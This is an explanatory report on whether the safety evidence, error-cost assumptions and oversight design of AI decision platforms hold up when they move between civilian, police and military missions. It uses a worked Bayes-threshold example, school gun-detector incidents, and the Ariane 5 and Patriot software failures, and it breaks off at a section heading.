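# Whether safety properties carry over when one AI platform moves between civilian, policing and combat missions

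## What changes when a platform changes mission

A sensor-fusion and decision platform is general-purpose software that combines data from many sources, helps people decide how to act on it, and is configured separately for each customer. Palantir, an American company that began in 2003 with software for US counterterrorism, sells one family of such platforms widely. Computer Weekly's *Palantir* describes its work for London's Metropolitan Police and for Britain's National Health Service, where the platform involves the records of 67 million people. Liberty Investigates' *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network* lists the Israeli military and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement among Palantir's customers.

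A platform's "mission" here means the task, the setting, the people affected and the legal authority under which someone uses it. Whether the reasons for trusting a platform still hold when its mission changes depends a good deal on which part of the platform they concern, so it helps to examine the parts separately.

### From sensor to decision

Anduril is a US defence company whose Lattice software connects sensors, vehicles and operators. Anduril and Palantir both publish technical manuals, which together cover the whole chain.

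The chain starts when the platform takes in data. Palantir's *The Ontology system* lists business databases, maps, documents and live sensors as possible inputs. The software turns these into objects, such as a patient, a bed, an aircraft or a flight, that have properties and links. Anduril calls the objects in Lattice entities. Its *Entities overview* calls an entity a "track" if it is a contact that friendly forces do not directly control, such as an aircraft on radar or a person whom a computer-vision model has detected in a tower's camera images.

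The next step is matching. If a radar and a camera both pick up the same truck, the software has to show the operator only one. Anduril's *Entity*, a reference page for the data format, describes automatic correlators that group tracks and use one to represent the group. An operator who disagrees can split the group, and the correlator cannot rejoin the tracks later. But a human decision outranks an automatic one only if both have the same reach across the network. A decision kept local to one node outranks any decision arriving from other nodes, whether a person or software made it. Read literally, this means an automatic match kept local to one node overrides a human correction sent from another. Hospital software faces a similar problem when it decides whether two records for J. Smith belong to one patient, and a wrong merge there also carries errors into every later step.

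Classification puts a label on the object. Lattice's labels are friendly, assumed friendly, neutral, suspicious, hostile and unknown, and an operator can mark a track hostile by hand under local standard operating procedures. The label is accompanied by a track-quality number from 0 to 15, a count of sensor hits and an ellipse showing where the object probably is. These describe how well the sensors are following the object, not how likely it is to be an enemy. When a model does produce a score for the thing being sought, somebody must choose the threshold above which the system raises an alarm or a person acts.

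The results appear on a shared display, which Anduril calls a common operational picture. The picture is provisional by design. An entity may lack fields that no sensor has supplied yet, copies on different nodes take time to converge, and the service behind the picture stores only the current state.

The platform or its user can propose an action from the display. Anduril's *Tasks overview* describes tasks that can be assigned to a robot, a group or a person, and each task must have a field naming the operator or software that created it. In Palantir's platform, an action's logic can be a simple business rule, a conventional machine-learning model or a call to a large language model.

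Last, Palantir's *Action log* records who decided what, when and in what context. The customer has to switch it on, and it covers only successful actions submitted after that. Separate tools count failures and keep the full edit history of an object.

### The shared core and the local settings

Some parts of these platforms are the same everywhere. Anduril uses standardised data models across all its products. Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, describes Gotham (aimed at defence and intelligence) and Foundry (aimed at organisations generally) as differing in specific functions but sharing an approach. It places the same Ontology, the layer that maps data to objects and actions, at the centre of both. Another product, Apollo, delivers updates to both.

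Customers control the rest. They decide which data sources to connect, which models to run and what data to train them on, where to set the thresholds, who may see which rows of a table, and what staff must do when an alarm goes off. They can also set conditions on actions. Palantir's *Submission criteria* gives the example of an airline that lets someone change the aircraft on a flight only if that person belongs to the right group and the aircraft has the right status at that moment. A military customer could use the same feature to require a commander's approval, or leave it unused.

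So a statement such as "this platform has run safely for ten years" is ambiguous. It may be true of the data model and permission system, yet be very little evidence that a classifier and a threshold installed last month are safe.

### Three properties to follow

A safety property is a feature of a system that keeps harm within accepted limits in a stated mission, or a supported claim that the system does so. Three safety properties matter most when the mission changes.

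*Validation evidence* consists of the tests and operating records showing that a system performs adequately for a stated use. Suppose engineers test a camera tower's person detector on people crossing open desert in daylight. The results support a claim about the detector's performance in that setting, but not on a crowded street. The street lies outside its operating conditions, which are the range of inputs, environments, users and adversaries for which the engineers designed and tested it. In *Mind the Gap*, a critique of the military use of commercial AI models, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) write that defence and other safety-critical fields have traditionally judged a system's fitness against a scoped and falsifiable claim. They criticise the debate over military AI for largely skipping this step.

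An *error-cost assumption* is a judgement of how bad a false positive (an alarm when the thing sought is absent) is compared with a false negative (no alarm when it is present). A hospital that wants early warning of sepsis may accept many false alarms, since each takes a nurse only a few minutes to check and a missed case can be fatal. This judgement is built into the alarm threshold, often without being written down, so anyone who copies the threshold also adopts the judgement.

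*Oversight design* covers the people, time, powers, records and outside bodies arranged to catch and correct errors. Palantir's *Checkpoints* describes one small component, a prompt that interrupts a sensitive step, asks the user to justify it, and keeps the answer for an administrator to review. The prompt can help catch errors only if an administrator has the time to read the answers and the authority to act on them, which no software vendor can supply.

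### Why safety belongs to the system and its setting

All three properties refer to a stated use, and an old argument in engineering supports this. Its best-known advocate is Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT who studies accidents involving software. Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes its central claim from her book *Engineering a Safer World*: "Safety is a system property, not a component property."

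In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Leveson (2013) argues that software has no physical existence and cannot hurt anyone by itself. Whether it contributes to harm depends on the program's logic, the hardware it runs on, the state of whatever it controls or affects, and the state of the environment. On this reasoning, if any of these changes, past experience no longer counts unless someone can show that the change will not lead to an accident.

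A second line of argument separates reliability from safety. Reliable software consistently does what its designers specified. In the five losses between 1996 and 1999 that Leveson studies in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the software mostly did this, but the specification was wrong for the situation. Leveson therefore argues that safe use in one setting gives no information about safety in another. Reused software is probably less safe than new software, because its designers made their choices for a different system and on different assumptions.

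One of the five cases involved only a small change of mission, from one Mars probe to another run by the same agency. By its developers' account, the team behind NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter reused thruster software from an earlier probe, Mars Global Surveyor, and replaced one equation to suit a different size of thruster. The old equation included an inconspicuous factor of 4.45 that converted English units to metric. Nobody noticed it, so the new equation left it out. Technical managers had accepted the argument that the software was just like the earlier probe's. Testers checked the output against figures they had worked out by hand, but those figures contained the same mistake, so the test passed. The orbiter reached Mars in September 1999 on too low a path and was lost in the atmosphere. NASA's official report puts more of the blame on programmers who did not follow the interface specification.

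Peter Ladkin disagreed on the mailing list, defending a statistical argument that treats a long record of successful running as evidence for software. He pointed to its use in assessing emergency systems at English nuclear power plants. Leveson replied that experience from those plants could not carry over to other systems. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the statistical argument only works if future inputs resemble past ones, and a new mission is where that condition is most likely to fail. "No information" seems too strong for a data platform. Ten years of use in hospitals is decent evidence that the database will not lose records under load, which an army would want to know, but very weak evidence about whom the army's classifier will mislabel. Leveson's practical conclusion is also milder than the slogan, allowing engineers to reuse software if they analyse its safety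 in the new setting and don't rely on testing alone.

The argument comes from rockets and probes, where software moves valves directly. In most of the missions considered here, software acts through people who read a screen. The argument still applies, but the operators are one more thing that can change. *Safety III* (2026), a restatement of the approach from MIT, applies it to medicine, treating pacemakers, infection-control procedures and electronic health records as components of a health-care system that itself needs to be designed for safety.

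### Civilian, policing and combat missions

How far apart are the settings? In broad terms:

| | Civilian service | Policing | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Patients, travellers, claimants | Suspects, and everyone the police scan while looking for them | Enemy fighters, friendly troops, civilians nearby |
| Cooperation | Usual; fraud is the exception | Some people evade; many do not know that a system is examining them | The enemy hides, jams and plants false signals |
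| Time to decide | Often minutes to weeks | Seconds on the street, months in an investigation | Seconds against an incoming drone, days for a planned strike |
| Permitted force | Almost none | Search and arrest; lethal force as a last resort | Lethal force against lawful targets |
| Remedies for the wronged | Complaint, regulator, lawsuit | Court challenge, complaints body, compensation claim | Military inquiry, sometimes a discretionary payment, seldom a court |

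The columns describe missions rather than customers, so an army that schedules truck repairs is running something close to a civilian mission. The Metropolitan Police pilot that Computer Weekly describes used sickness records and complaint histories because it looked at the force's own staff.

Deception does the most damage to validation evidence. Testers sample inputs and assume that those in the field will be similar. Leveson's mailing-list post cites NASA flight data in which software errors came in bursts, apparently when an aircraft flew close to a boundary in the program's logic, so the inputs that caused errors were not random. Those errors occurred without anyone trying to cause them, but an enemy will look for such boundaries. Khlaaf and colleagues add that commercial AI models create more openings for attack, since an outsider can extract training data or copy a model's behaviour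 just by querying it.

The force a platform is permitted to use changes how much harm an error can do. The same false alarm can lead to a wasted check, a wrongful arrest or a death, and only the wasted check is easy to undo. Oversight also depends on how much time reviewers have and what remedies are available to the people affected. A reviewer with a week can ask for the original record, but one with eight seconds can do little more than agree or refuse. A patient who finds an error in a file can complain, which gives the hospital a second chance to discover that its system is wrong. People killed in a strike cannot complain, and survivors may never learn that software was involved, so a combat system loses a source of corrections that a civilian one gets with almost no effort.

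### Function creep

A platform's mission can change openly, by contract, or gradually. Gradual change is usually called function creep, the spread of a system or its data beyond its approved uses. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to a site and is later used to track their attendance or check whether they are wearing face masks.

Hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep", but Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data. Such a change turns the system into a different kind of thing almost unnoticed, so people can reasonably contest it afterwards. People who call something function creep are alleging that a series of small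 steps added up to a difference in kind, and demanding the debate that never took place.

HfG Karlsruhe's *function creep* summarises an objection from an essay by Arif Kornweitz that the makers of algorithmic systems build them to be multifunctional, so creep is how they normally operate, not a technical exception. This is plainly right about a platform's shared core, which has no single proper use to depart from. It is less convincing about a deployment. A hospital's configuration has a purpose, a legal basis and, ideally, some tests behind it, and staff can depart from all of these without changing any code, just by giving one more team access or connecting one more data source.

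Data can move to a new mission too, even if the software doesn't. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that personal information collected to target advertisements or answer search queries also works as intelligence, and that AI models trained on it can carry it into surveillance and targeting.

### The case for sharing

Hospitals and brigades still have reasons to share a platform rather than each write their own software. The most obvious is money. In July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) folded 75 Palantir-related contracts into a single agreement and promised significant savings. The U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition* estimates that its first group of enterprise contracts, of which Palantir's is only one, could save up to $5.3 billion over their life. Another reason is speed. Palantir claims in its annual report that customers can have its software ready in days, while developing their own might take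 months or years.

The safety arguments for sharing a platform are stronger than critics sometimes allow. Many users run the same code, so when one of them finds a fault, it can be fixed for the rest. Apollo can send a security fix to many installations without waiting for each customer's engineers. Palantir's *Audit logs* describes records of who did what, when and where, in a format that an investigator can learn once and reuse. A small agency building its own system might never create such records. Leveson also grants that people often introduce errors when they change working software, particularly if they did not write it.

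These benefits mostly apply to the core. A large group of users will find a crash that affects them all, but probably not a misclassification that occurs only in the winter conditions one army faces. Frequent updates can close security holes everywhere, but they also change the software in places where somebody had tested the previous version for a particular job.

The savings also depend on which costs the buyer counts. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose AI models make it much cheaper to convert civilian technology to military use, and it counts testing in the military context as part of the cost. A conversion that skips this testing will look cheaper still. The analysis Leveson asks for also gets harder as a product gets more general, because vendors of off-the-shelf software add features to suit many buyers. Leveson advises that reused software contain only the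 features its critical functions need, which is nearly the opposite of how vendors sell a platform to airlines, hospitals and armies.

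## One detector in three missions: a worked example of error costs

Suppose a mountain rescue team, a police force and an army all install the same detector, with identical software and test results. The figures in this example are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and they don't describe a real product.

The detector searches camera images for a target, which might be a lost hiker, a person with a gun or an intruder. It raises an alarm in 95% of cases where the target is present and 1% of cases where it is absent.

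### When to act on an alarm

Let $p$ be the probability that the target is present, given everything the decision-maker knows. Someone who acts will be wrong with probability $1-p$, at a cost of $C_{FP}$, the cost of a false positive. Someone who holds back will be wrong with probability $p$, at a cost of $C_{FN}$, the cost of a false negative. Acting has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

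Elkan (2001) derives a slightly more general version of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, where correct decisions can also have costs. Each $C$ is then how much more the error costs than the correct decision in the same case. Multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change the decision, so only their ratio matters, and the unit need not be money. The rule can also favour an action that is probably mistaken, as in Elkan's example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

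Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, credit Pauker and Kassirer with independently introducing cost-sensitive evaluation to medicine. They also explain that the rule requires calibrated scores, meaning that among cases that score 90%, the target should be present nine times in ten. For a single fixed decision, a score only has to place cases on the correct side of the threshold, but a new mission can move the threshold to a part of the scale that nobody has checked.

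### How many alarms are true

The base rate, $\pi$, is the share of cases examined in which the target is actually present. Out of $N$ cases, $\pi N$ contain the target and the detector raises an alarm on 95% of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ do not, and it raises an alarm on 1% of those. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

$$P(\text{target}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)}.$$

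The table applies this calculation, known as Bayes' rule, to 100,000 cases in each mission. It also shows an assumed cost ratio and the probability above which acting is the better choice under the decision rule.

| Illustrative mission | Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share true | Cost of false positive to false negative | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
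| Armed police stop | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.94% | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Military perimeter under attack | 1 in 20 | 4,750 | 950 | 83% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The same perimeter beside a town | 1 in 500 | 190 | 998 | 16% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The rescuers should follow up every alarm, although more than nine in ten are false, because a false alarm means only a detour and a miss may mean a death. Their alarms are far enough above the threshold for acting that they should probably make the detector more sensitive, to catch some of the hikers it now misses. In practice, however, the rule treats each case separately, which a team with one helicopter can't do. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) treats decisions under a fixed quota as a different problem, in which ranking the cases correctly matters most.

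If the police acted on every alarm, about 105 unarmed people would face drawn guns for each armed person. The share of true alarms is roughly a hundredth of what the rule requires.

The perimeter is the most awkward case, because the detector works well there until the army moves it. Beside a town, far more of the people passing the camera are harmless, so the share of true alarms falls from 83% to 16%, even though the detector and the assumed cost ratio are unchanged. Equal costs would also be hard to defend next to people's homes, and at 10 to 1 the army, too, would need 91% of its alarms to be true.

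Real police sensors can do much better than 0.94%, depending on what they look for. San Jose, California, tested a gunshot detector from Flock Safety in 2023. Wired (2024) reported that it produced 123 alerts in four months, of which the city confirmed 50% as gunfire and 34% as false. That record might justify sending a patrol car to look, but not an action with a 91% threshold. The alert count also doesn't include any shots the system missed.

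### What a human reviewer would have to add

The usual answer to a poor share of true alarms is to have a person check each one before anybody acts. Odds make it easy to work out how good that check has to be. The odds of an event are $p/(1-p)$, and Bayes' rule in this form is a multiplication:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{target})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no target})}.$$

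For the detector's alarm, the fraction on the right is 0.95/0.01, or 95. In the police case, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and an alarm raises them to about 1 to 105. A threshold of 91% means odds of 10 to 1, so the human check must multiply the odds after the alarm by about 1,050. Beside the town, with equal error costs, it would need to multiply them by only about five.

The 1,050 requirement is demanding. If the police scan a million people, the detector flags 95 who are armed and 9,999 who are not. To meet the requirement, a reviewer who correctly confirms all 95 can wrongly confirm at most nine of the 9,999. Proving that a reviewer is this good would also be hard, because the reviewer would have to correctly reject about 3,150 false alarms in a row for testers to be 95% confident of it.

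A reviewer who sees only the same image and score cannot supply this. If the score were the correct probability given everything in the image, the reviewer's opinion of that image would add nothing. In practice reviewers do add something, because real detectors overlook things and a person may recognise a bag of crisps where the software did not. But the false alarms that reach reviewers come from the 1% of unarmed people who looked most like gunmen on camera, often because of bad light or an odd angle, and those images are the most likely to mislead a person too.

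A real example comes from Baltimore County, Maryland, where schools use Omnilert's software to look for guns in security camera footage. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports findings by the state's inspector general for education. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. If they never discarded a real gun, this multiplied the odds that a flagged object was a gun by about 25, which is useful but only about a fortieth of the 1,050 needed. Of the alerts that then went to the school district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Matthews points out that this doesn't mean the other 99% were errors, since some of them showed replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.

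One of those alerts, on 20 October 2025, concerned Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School. According to a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. Given the overall record, it is hard to believe that 90% of alerts with that score are correct, although the record covers all alerts and the highest-scoring ones may be right more often. Omnilert's staff passed the alert on.

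Human reviewers reached the right answer at the next check. According to a timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and district safety staff and a police representative had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to a school police officer, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. Fifteen people had received the original notification, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, and the inspector general found that zooming in on the picture on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. The oversight design let one person unknowingly restart the response after the alert had been cancelled.

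In Florida, the reviewers themselves seem to have made the mistake. Software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun, and the school went into lockdown. ZeroEyes has human analysts confirm each alert before notifying anyone, but TechSpot wrote that this check "apparently failed". It also noted that ZeroEyes has published little about its false-positive rate.

Experiments on face matching, where a person decides whether two photographs show the same individual, help explain why. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, had 376 volunteers rate how similar pairs of faces were. Seeing an earlier verdict shifted the volunteers' judgements, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people judging masked faces with an algorithm's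 verdict in view accepted 59 to 67% of true matches and 21 to 32% of false ones, so a "yes" from them multiplied the odds of a true match by only two or three. Masked strangers are a hard test, and a trained reviewer looking for guns may do a good deal better, but two or three is very far from 1,050.

An armed response leaves little time, and time pressure makes people rely more on automation, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people followed the on-screen verdict even after being told to ignore it.

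*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses one remedy, which is to show the software's answer only after the person has decided. This should reduce the software's influence on the person, but both judgements still rest on the same image. Multiplying the odds by a large factor requires new information, such as a view from another camera angle or a phone call to a teacher standing nearby. Two checks that fail independently would be enough if each multiplied the odds by 33.

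The police could also start by sending a staff member to look, which has a far smaller $C_{FP}$ than an armed stop. At 0.94%, this is worthwhile if missing a gun is more than about 105 times as bad as a needless walk across the car park, and most people would probably agree that it is.

### What recalibration can fix

If the base rate is the only thing that differs between two missions, engineers can correct the scores without retraining the model. They multiply the old odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones:

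$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

At the perimeter under attack, the odds that an alarm is correct are 5:1. Beside the town, the base-rate odds drop from 1:19 to 1:499, so the army multiplies 5 by 19/499 to get odds of 0.19, or a probability of 16%, which matches the table.

The new base rate has to come from the new setting. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) warns against taking it from the proportions in a study sample, which researchers often fix for convenience. If half the people in a test set carry guns, a police force cannot infer from that how many people on the street do.

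If the new base rate is unknown, it can sometimes be estimated from unlabelled cases. The method in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) first scores the new cases using the base rate in the training data, then takes the average score as the new estimate of the base rate. It corrects every score to fit that estimate, averages them again, and repeats until the estimate settles.

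They tested this with neural networks trained on equal numbers of each class. On three medical data sets where the true base rate was 20%, the correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer. Knowing the true base rate would have added at most a few more points.

The method is much less promising for rare targets. On artificial data with a true base rate of 10%, the lowest rate tested, the average estimate was 14.7%. An error of this size would make the estimate useless in the police example. If the force believed that 1 person in 100 was armed, when the truth was 1 in 10,000, it would calculate that 49% of its alarms were true instead of the correct 0.94%. Counting by hand is slow too, since a sample of 10,000 passers-by would contain one armed person on average.

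Saerens and colleagues also assume that each class looks the same as it did in training, and a change of mission can easily break this assumption. Suppose the people near the town carry tools and umbrellas, and the detector's false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%. Now 3.7% of alarms are correct, but the recalibrated score is still 16%. A calculation based only on the base rate cannot reveal this difference, so someone has to collect and label images from the town.

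*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* offers a partial solution, which is to divide each class into subclasses and let their proportions change. That could help if the town has more cyclists and fewer deer than the old site, but only if the training data contained both.

New sensors make the same problem worse, because every image or signal may look different. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania was one of several schools that agreed to help train a weapons detector that uses Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school switched the detector off after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

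Camouflage and deception are harder still, since an opponent can keep changing what the target looks like. Camouflage lowers the 95% detection rate, and nobody can tell by how much from tests on people who were not hiding. Decoys raise the false alarm rate. If an enemy sends ten decoys for every real intruder and the detector cannot tell them apart, at most one alarm in eleven is real, however good the original test results were. Even fresh data soon goes out of date, because the enemy can respond to whatever the new version has learned to detect.

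### Can anyone put a price on a life?

Many people will object that lives and liberty have no price, so a formula that requires $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ should not be used to decide whether to stop or shoot someone.

The standard reply is that every threshold implies a ratio. Rearranging the formula shows that a threshold of $t$ implies that a false positive is $t/(1-t)$ times as bad as a false negative. At 50% the two are equally bad, at 90% the false positive is nine times as bad, and at 99% it is 99 times as bad. Someone who believes that nothing could justify even one wrongful stop has a threshold of 100% and in practice will never stop anybody.

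Declining to choose a threshold does not avoid the problem either. Elkan observes that standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues point out that optimising for accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which few legal or ethical traditions would accept.

This reply works only if the scores are calibrated; otherwise the threshold implies a ratio that nobody intended. It also doesn't show that a favourable ratio makes an action permissible. A law may forbid police to stop a person without grounds specific to that person, whatever the ratio. The calculation also leaves out who is harmed by an error. The test was at least meant to protect the patient who has a needless biopsy, whereas an innocent person whom police stop at gunpoint is harmed mostly for the benefit of others.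 A sensible approach is to settle first which actions are off limits, and to use the ratio only to choose among the rest.

Writing the ratio down at least shows where people disagree. The 10 to 1 in the police example is an assumption, and a school official might reject it. Someone who thinks missing a gunman is 100 times worse than an armed stop of an unarmed student would have a threshold of 0.99%, and the bare alarm, at 0.94%, almost reaches it. If the ratio is above about 105 to 1, the rule favours sending armed officers to every alarm.

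A great deal therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' lawsuit, in which they say that eight officers ran at the four boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed them on their knees. One officer later thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". $C_{FP}$ should include the chance that a frightened teenager does run, as well as the therapy that Allen now needs, according to what his grandfather told The Banner.

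Misses are a real risk too. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose AI system identified six actual firearms. Omnilert is also being sued by a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, which killed another student, Josselin Corea Escalante. Matthews reports that the complaint alleges the software failed to identify the gunman's pistol before the shooting began, and that the company had not properly disclosed how much detection depends on lighting, distance and camera placement. Better cameras in better places could reduce both false alarms and misses, whereas moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

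## Reused control software: Ariane 5, the Patriot missile and the 737 MAX

The detector in the worked example was imaginary, but engineers have moved real software between missions for decades. Some of these moves ended in disaster, and official investigators could often work out what went wrong because the software was ordinary control code with no machine learning. Their reports show in unusual detail how a good safety record can stop applying. They can't show how often reuse fails, because successful reuse doesn't lead to an inquiry.

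### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 swerved off course, broke up and exploded on its first flight, about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the official inquiry, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the inertial reference system. This unit measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving, and the main computer uses those measurements to steer. Ariane 5 carried two of the units, one active and one on standby. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, an earlier rocket on which it had worked well.

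The error occurred in a routine that aligns the unit before launch. One of its results, the horizontal bias, depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 37 seconds after engine ignition, the value became too large to convert, and the program had no code to handle the resulting error.

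Engineers had left that code out on purpose. They aimed to use at most 80% of the computer's capacity, so they couldn't protect every conversion. They identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that physics limited the values or that the margin was large. The margin was adequate on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 followed a different path in which horizontal speed built up five times as fast. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three variables against trajectory data, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

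The routine had no use by the time it failed, because it assumes that the rocket is standing still and its results are meaningless after lift-off. The designers of the earlier Ariane rockets had let it keep running so that, if someone halted the countdown in the last few seconds, the launch team could restart without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but its developers kept it "for commonality reasons", presumably because they did not want to change software that worked. On Ariane 5 the routine would have stopped by itself 47 seconds after ignition, about ten seconds after it failed.

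The standby unit could not take over because it ran the same software, measured the same motion and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic message and shut down. The main computer treated the message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The instruction to shut down was based on the designers' expectation that errors would come from random hardware faults, which seldom hit two units at once. In that case, shutting down a healthy unit by mistake does little harm, while relying on a broken one could destroy the rocket. But a mistake in shared software can affect both units at once, which makes shutting them down the greater danger. The board concluded that the rule had switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment", and that the units should have gone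 on supplying their best estimates.

Some of the validation evidence carried over. The supplier had tested the hardware in harsher conditions than Ariane 5 was likely to meet, and it worked during the flight. But nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's flight path, although a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. Engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight with a software model in place of the real unit. They had planned to include the real unit but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered it already fully qualified and partly because the test signals would have been too imprecise. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but it saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

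The reviewers might have caught the problem, but the source code contained no justification for leaving the variables unprotected, and the volume of documents effectively hid the decision from outsiders. The board found that "specification and design errors" in the unit's software caused the loss, and it named the review process as a contributory factor. Its recommendations included putting trajectory data into test requirements, stating every restriction on a component's use, and bringing in outside reviewers to examine the substance of arguments. It also wanted engineers, contrary to the programme's habit, to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

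### The Patriot's clock, 1991

Engineers designed the Patriot, a US Army air defence system, to protect Europe from Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to Mach 2. A battery was supposed to move often to avoid detection, operating for only a few hours in each place. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead used it to defend fixed sites against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about Mach 5.

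On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, attributes the failure to a software timing error that grew for as long as the system stayed on. The battery had been running for over 100 hours.

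After the radar first detects a missile, the software predicts where it will be next and processes only signals from a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits.

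The mathematics is in an article by a computer scientist, Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, published in 1992. The stored value was too small by a fraction of $2^{-20}$, or roughly one part in a million. Each tick therefore lost

$$0.1\times 2^{-20} \approx 0.000000095 \text{ seconds}.$$

In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the total error was

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}.$$

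GAO calculated that this moved the range gate by 687 metres, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the Mach 5 speed GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres, but the Scud was outside the gate either way. Data from Israel's Patriots showed the gate shifting by 20% after eight hours, and the Army's project office said that tracking fails at 50%. The shift is proportional to running time, so the limit was about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had run for five times that.

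Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, not on how long the battery has been running. If the software makes both times too small by the same fraction $\varepsilon$, the interval is almost exactly right:

$$t_2(1-\varepsilon)-t_1(1-\varepsilon)=(t_2-t_1)(1-\varepsilon).$$

For pulses one second apart, the error would be a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

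Skeel made further inquiries and learned that the error had stopped cancelling because of changes made for the new mission. The original software was about 20 years old. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the clock's time, which the program needed in about half a dozen places. They did not insert it in all of them. The program could then subtract an old, inaccurate time from a new, accurate one:

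$$t_2-t_1(1-\varepsilon)=(t_2-t_1)+\varepsilon t_1.$$

The extra term, $\varepsilon t_1$, grows with running time and reaches 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. By Skeel's account, the battery would have had no serious timing error if programmers had either left the conversion alone or replaced it everywhere. Skeel doesn't name a source for the incomplete change, and GAO doesn't describe it. But GAO's explanation seems to work only if something like it happened, since the error in the interval would otherwise have been negligible.

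The Army knew about the shift two weeks before the attack. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided not to attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and the project office received their data on 11 February. Officials assumed that the Israelis were unusual in running their batteries for eight hours or more. They still released a correction on 16 February, but they never used the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how many hours that meant.

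Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, so an instruction to do so every few hours might have been enough. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Even a perfect clock might not have saved the soldiers because, as Skeel mentions, there were serious doubts about whether the Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

### Allied aircraft in the Patriot's sky, 2003

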